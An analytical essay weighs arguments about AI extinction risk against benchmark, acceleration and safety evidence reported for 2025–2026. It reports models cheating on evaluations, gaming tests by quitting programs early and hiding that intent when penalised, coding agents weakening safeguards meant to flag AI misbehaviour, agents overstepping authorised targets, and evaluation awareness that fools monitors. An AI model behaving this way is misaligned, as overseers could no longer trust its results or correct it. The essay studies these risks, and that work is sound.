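He has also written a rule that his critics could use against him. In a 2007 blog post, he pointed out that if seeing something would make you more confident in a theory, then not seeing it has to make you less confident. Suppose that you give his theory a 50 percent chance. You think a new model will misbehave in a certain test with probability 0.6 if the theory is true and 0.3 if it is false. If the model misbehaves, your confidence should rise to

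0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 67 percent.

If it behaves well, your confidence should fall to

0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 36 percent.

Yudkowsky and Soares could say that both changes should be much smaller, because tests on weak models reveal little. But they can't count the blackmail as evidence for their view while treating good behaviour in the same test as irrelevant.

Barnett and colleagues also criticise the comparison between AI training and evolution. Evolution can change an animal's behaviour only through its genes, which contain none of what the animal learns in its lifetime. Training adjusts every number in a model directly, which is more like the way a brain learns. They conclude that "you do get what you train for". This isn't entirely reassuring, because people can train for the wrong thing, just as the people in Wiener's example gave their war machine the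 wrong rules.

### Predictions that come due sooner

If the argument for an extinction warning is right, we should expect to see certain things well before a superintelligence exists. This table gives an example for each step of the argument, with a result that should make a worried person less worried.

| Step | What we should see if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines pass human ability | AI completes longer and harder tasks | Years of heavy spending with little improvement |
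| They speed up their own improvement | AI does more of the research, and progress gets faster | AI does most of the research, and progress is no faster |
| Their aims differ from ours | Models learn to game their tests, and repairs fail in new situations | Gaming becomes rarer in more capable models, even when they can't tell that they are being tested |
| We cannot correct them | Models get round their overseers more skilfully as they improve | Capable models reliably accept correction, even when it stops them finishing a task |

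None of these results would settle whether humanity will survive. But anyone who still claimed a 99.5 percent chance of doom after seeing everything in the right-hand column would deserve Andreessen's criticism.

Some people have made dated predictions. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, depended on AI agents becoming "great at helping with AI research" by the end of that year. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (July 2025) replied that there was "not a shred of evidence" that agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. It also reported that the industry seemed to have recognised that bigger training runs were bringing smaller improvements.

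The scenario and Brookings's scepticism both turned out to be partly wrong. Anthropic estimates that Claude led less than 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026, so the scenario's timing was too early. By August the figure was 26 percent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). "Leading" here means completing most of a task from a broad instruction, with people supervising, and Anthropic relied partly on Claude's own ratings to calculate the share. Even so, the increase undercut Brookings's scepticism little more than a year after Brookings expressed it.

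People who study AI closely can also underestimate it. One group measured the length of problems that models can solve without writing out their reasoning, where length is the time a person needs to solve them. It forecast that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can probably already solve problems of 15 to 40 minutes this way. This matters for safety because some monitoring systems read a model's written reasoning and can't detect reasoning that the model does without writing it down.

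### Longer tasks and harder mathematics

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from an organisation called METR. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. The model's "time horizon" is how long people take to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. In early 2025 the best model had a time horizon of about an hour.

METR has since nearly run out of tasks that are long enough for its measurements. It called one result in 2026 "the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks". Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

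METR also could not give a reliable time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. This result supports the first step of the argument, though imprecisely. It also supports the third, because a model that cheats on a test is doing something other than what the tester wanted.

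In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. The best models solved about 2 percent of them. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, thought AI would probably be unable to solve the hardest ones for at least several years. Epoch added an even harder tier in July 2025. In September 2026, the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on the revised version of that tier.

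These results leave little doubt that machines can surpass humans in some demanding fields. They provide less evidence about work in which nobody can check the answer quickly. METR (2026) warned in July that an agent might do well on textbook problems in AI research without being able to improve the highly refined methods that the leading labs use.

### Three things nobody had seen in 2025

Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis made the evidence-based case against the warnings in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (late November 2025). He argues that sixty years after Good's paper, nobody had observed any of the three things the warnings depend on: sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness, or misalignment that engineers can't fix. A year later, we can check whether each is still unobserved.

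El Louadi found "exactly zero instances" of the sustained self-improvement Good described. But for most of the sixty years since Good described it, no machine could do AI research, so the lack of an intelligence explosion is weak evidence about what happens once machines can.

El Louadi's main evidence is a graph in which AI improves smoothly from 2012 to 2025, without the sudden upward turn that an intelligence explosion would produce. But El Louadi drew the line by using a known formula to convert growth in computing power into expected improvement, not by measuring performance, so it will be smooth even if something else is speeding up progress.

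A second graph shows spending on AI rising from $52 billion to $250 billion a year while the annual gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. The gains shrank because models were getting close to full marks. A student who goes from 90 to 94 percent may have learned as much as one who goes from 60 to 76.

Measures that combine many tests did show progress speeding up. Epoch AI found that the best score on its combined index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. El Louadi was therefore wrong to say that progress had not accelerated, but right that the machines had not caused the acceleration, since people invented the reasoning method.

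Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research came in November 2026. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

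METR acknowledged weaknesses in its estimate. Different ways of analysing the tests gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders therefore cannot check much of the analysis themselves.

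Even if METR is right, a single doubling of speed is not an intelligence explosion, which requires each improvement to bring the next one sooner. We would need several such measurements to see whether this is happening. People also still direct the work. In interviews conducted by OpenAI, its researchers credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, although they said that the model's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the next version. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

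El Louadi doesn't define **strategic awareness** closely. In a weak sense, it means a model recognises its own situation and acts accordingly, for example by behaving differently when it seems to be in a test. Developers now regard this as a practical problem. In its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists "evaluation awareness" among the limits on what its tests can show.

In a stronger sense, the phrase means that a model pursues its own plans over a long period and understands how power would help it. Nobody has shown a model doing this. The closest recent evidence is an October 2026 OpenAI report on two of its own coding agents, which had weakened safeguards designed to flag bad behaviour by AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) mentions the report. An agent might do this to escape detection or, less sinisterly, because a safeguard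 was getting in the way of its work, but the safeguard ends up equally weak in both cases.

**Misalignment that engineers can't fix.** El Louadi says that ordinary techniques have cut the rate of catastrophic failures "by orders of magnitude" every year. Some of the latest figures point in that direction. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the public product, did so 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

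This is good evidence that engineers can correct a fault once they know about it, but weaker evidence about faults they haven't found, because OpenAI designed the test around a failure it had already seen. The true failure rate could also be above zero despite the score of zero, since a model that passes 300 independent trials could still fail about 1 percent of the time. In a broader simulation with more than 54,000 tasks, Astra received roughly half as many serious warnings as its predecessor, which is much less than an order-of-magnitude improvement.

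Models that game their grading are a harder problem. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that a model learning to solve coding problems had found it could make a program quit before the tests ran. It often wrote in its reasoning that it intended to cheat. When the researchers penalised it for such thoughts, it learned to cheat without stating its intention. This shows that an attempted fix can hide a problem, though the misalignment isn't intractable, since the researchers noticed it and now advise against that kind of penalty.

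### Seven more months

OpenAI's figures can be used to work through the kind of extrapolation that often appears in these arguments. In September OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. In November OpenAI estimated how often agents finish such tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October.

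It is tempting to say that the rate doubled in seven months and will double again to 92 percent by May 2027. But another doubling would take it to 184 percent, which is impossible. A better method is to use odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, because odds can rise for ever without taking the success rate above 100 percent. The odds in March were

0.23 / 0.77 = 0.30,

and in October they were

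0.46 / 0.54 = 0.85.

They had multiplied by about 2.85. If they do so again, the odds in May 2027 will be about 2.43, which means a success rate of

2.43 / (1 + 2.43) = 71 percent.

Statisticians call this a straight line on a log-odds scale, because multiplying the odds by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount to their logarithm. This table also gives the result for longer tasks.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 | May 2027, if the trend continues |
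|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 71% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 66% |

The most obvious weakness is that two measurements can't show whether a trend is a straight line. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed what they ask agents to do. This could greatly affect the overall success rate, because agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. If researchers gave agents only these two kinds of task, and the share of monitoring went from 10 to 40 percent, the overall success rate would rise from about 30 to 47 percent without any improvement in the agents. The success rate could also understate improvement if researchers trusted better agents with harder problems.

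The tasks still left to people may be the difficult ones. OpenAI said in September that people still set its research priorities and that high-level planning was a tiny part of what agents did. Checking results also takes time. When OpenAI published a large batch of mathematical results from an internal model in October, it withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

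People might also decide to slow down. In September, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. A partial slowdown may have less effect than it seems to. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra to more secure systems, and the computing power for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week. Researchers gave most of the spare chips to other models, so the total hardly changed.

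Reaching 71 percent would not mean that AI could do research by itself. If a project consisted of ten such tasks and any failure ruined it, an agent working alone would finish only about 3 percent of projects. With a person to catch the failures, the same agent could save a lot of time. This is probably why researchers who complain of "AI slop" also value their agents highly. In OpenAI's survey, the median respondent would rather lose 40 percent of their team's staff than lose the best agents for three months.

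### From capability to loss of control

All of this evidence bears mainly on the first two steps of the argument, that machines pass human ability and speed up their own improvement. The tests that models cheat on are evidence for a mild form of the third. To get from there to a permanent loss of control, we need at least three more premises:

1. Serious faults survive in more capable models, in forms that tests don't reveal.
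2. People give those models enough access to do enormous harm.
3. Nobody manages to stop them or to recover afterwards.

The argument for extinction needs a further premise, that the machines then kill everyone. A higher score in mathematics doesn't by itself make any of these premises much more likely, though it makes the consequences worse if they are true. METR drew a similar distinction in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

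Companies' use of AI agents is making the second premise easier to accept. In October, OpenAI's researchers each ran an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays of agent time per day, and their agents work inside the systems that train the next models. Barnett and colleagues mainly disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about the third premise.

Yudkowsky and Soares think we get only one try, so every problem has to be fixed before an AI is strong enough to defeat us. Barnett and colleagues reply that there are many levels of power between helpless and all-powerful. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down, but it couldn't conquer the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar stage, in which people will see problems and fix them, as they did with cars and planes.

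Yudkowsky and Soares have compared AI to young dragons, which can burn you once they mature, however slowly they grow up. Barnett and colleagues object that since dragons don't exist, we have no idea whether raising them slowly would help. That is fair, but their argument assumes that the faults we see in intermediate AI systems will resemble the ones that matter later. Evaluation awareness is a reason to doubt this, because a model that recognises tests may look safer than it is. Still, we have already observed warnings directly at this intermediate stage, including the break-ins of 2026.

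Yampolskiy makes the third premise sound almost certain. In the argument that Koçak and colleagues attribute to him, he compares permanent AI safety to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more. But a bug isn't always a disaster. Suppose that the chance of an unrecoverable failure is 1 in 1,000 every year. Over a century, this adds up to

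1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5 percent.

If people learn from smaller failures and halve the yearly risk every ten years, the total is only about 2 percent, but it could be far higher than 9.5 percent if AI becomes more capable faster than people learn. We can't tell from the trends in mathematics or coding which of these will happen.

Optimists make untested forecasts too. LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and able to block these attempts like a spam filter. This may happen if the assistants are trustworthy, but the forecast is no better established than Yampolskiy's.

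### Assumptions that nobody mentions

A critic can question these missing premises without discussing golems or the motives of executives. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who study technology and society, did this by reviewing the academic literature. In September 2024 they searched two large databases for articles on AI and existential risk, removed duplicates and irrelevant results, and closely read the remaining 81 papers. At least two of the researchers read each paper.

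They found that many authors thought consciousness or self-awareness would help make AI uncontrollable. One expected AI to develop motives once it became aware of "its own mortality". Authors often moved from AI to AGI without explaining how one would lead to the other, and gave probabilities and dates that looked more scientific than they were.

The most useful finding is that almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money, data centres and political conditions that a dangerous AI would depend on. Bareis and colleagues mention trade conflicts over chips, financial bubbles and the concentration of computing power in a few companies. They propose questions for readers to ask, such as whether an author treats progress as inevitable, what would prove that people had lost control, and whether the author gains from drawing attention to AI.

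The questions are useful for testing the extrapolation to 71 percent, which assumes that OpenAI will have enough chips and money and that no government will intervene. They apply to sceptics' arguments too. El Louadi's smooth line also assumes that progress follows a formula.

The review is less convincing as a verdict on the warnings, however. Bareis and colleagues conclude that the feared futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible possibilities that policymakers should prioritise. But finding many weak papers doesn't refute the strongest version of an argument. Omohundro's reasoning about shutdown, for instance, doesn't depend on AI being conscious. The databases also leave out most books, blogs and company reports, where much of this debate takes place, and the search came before nearly all the evidence from 2026. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their sample misses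 some scientific views, though they mainly mean those of critics who publish elsewhere.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer a fuller alternative in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that people will adopt AI gradually and can keep control of it, as they have with other powerful tools. They still consider AI important, comparing it to electricity and the internet.

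Narayanan and Kapoor separate an invention from its effects. First somebody develops a method, then companies build products with it, and then people and institutions change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and retrain the workers. They expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals and power companies have good reasons to be careful and regulators make them wait. A high score on a test is therefore weak evidence of how soon AI will transform the economy.

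They also distinguish intelligence from power. Safety depends on what a system can do in the world, and people can limit that without making its aims perfect, by restricting its access, monitoring it, requiring human approval for certain actions, and building in ways to shut it down. Engineers already use such controls to guard against unreliable parts and dishonest employees. If these controls work, the fourth step of the standard argument fails even if the first three are true.

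This is a better objection than calling superintelligence a fairy tale, because its proponents make predictions and accept that AI will keep improving. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Controls of this kind would probably have prevented the break-ins, as Melanie Mitchell's account implies, but some of the world's best-funded AI companies had failed to apply them properly. Narayanan and Kapoor could cite this failure as a reason to improve the controls. So could Yudkowsky, although he would add that the controls won't hold against something much smarter than the people who designed them.

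The slow spread of technology is also less reassuring when it comes to AI labs, which can use a new model for their own research without persuading a hospital or waiting for a regulator. Agent use by the average OpenAI researcher grew elevenfold by October, and Claude's share of the leading role at Anthropic rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months. AI could therefore remain a normal technology for most of the economy while changing very quickly in the few places where people build it.

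Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor narrowed the disagreement by publishing a list of views they shared with several of the people behind *AI 2027*. Both groups agreed that alignment was unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and governments should watch for one. They also agreed that a strong form of AGI, if somebody built and deployed it in the near future, would not be a normal technology, but they still disagreed about how likely that was. METR's study is an example of the monitoring they had in mind, but a government trying to judge how close Anthropic was to an intelligence explosion would need to see the evidence that Anthropic removed.
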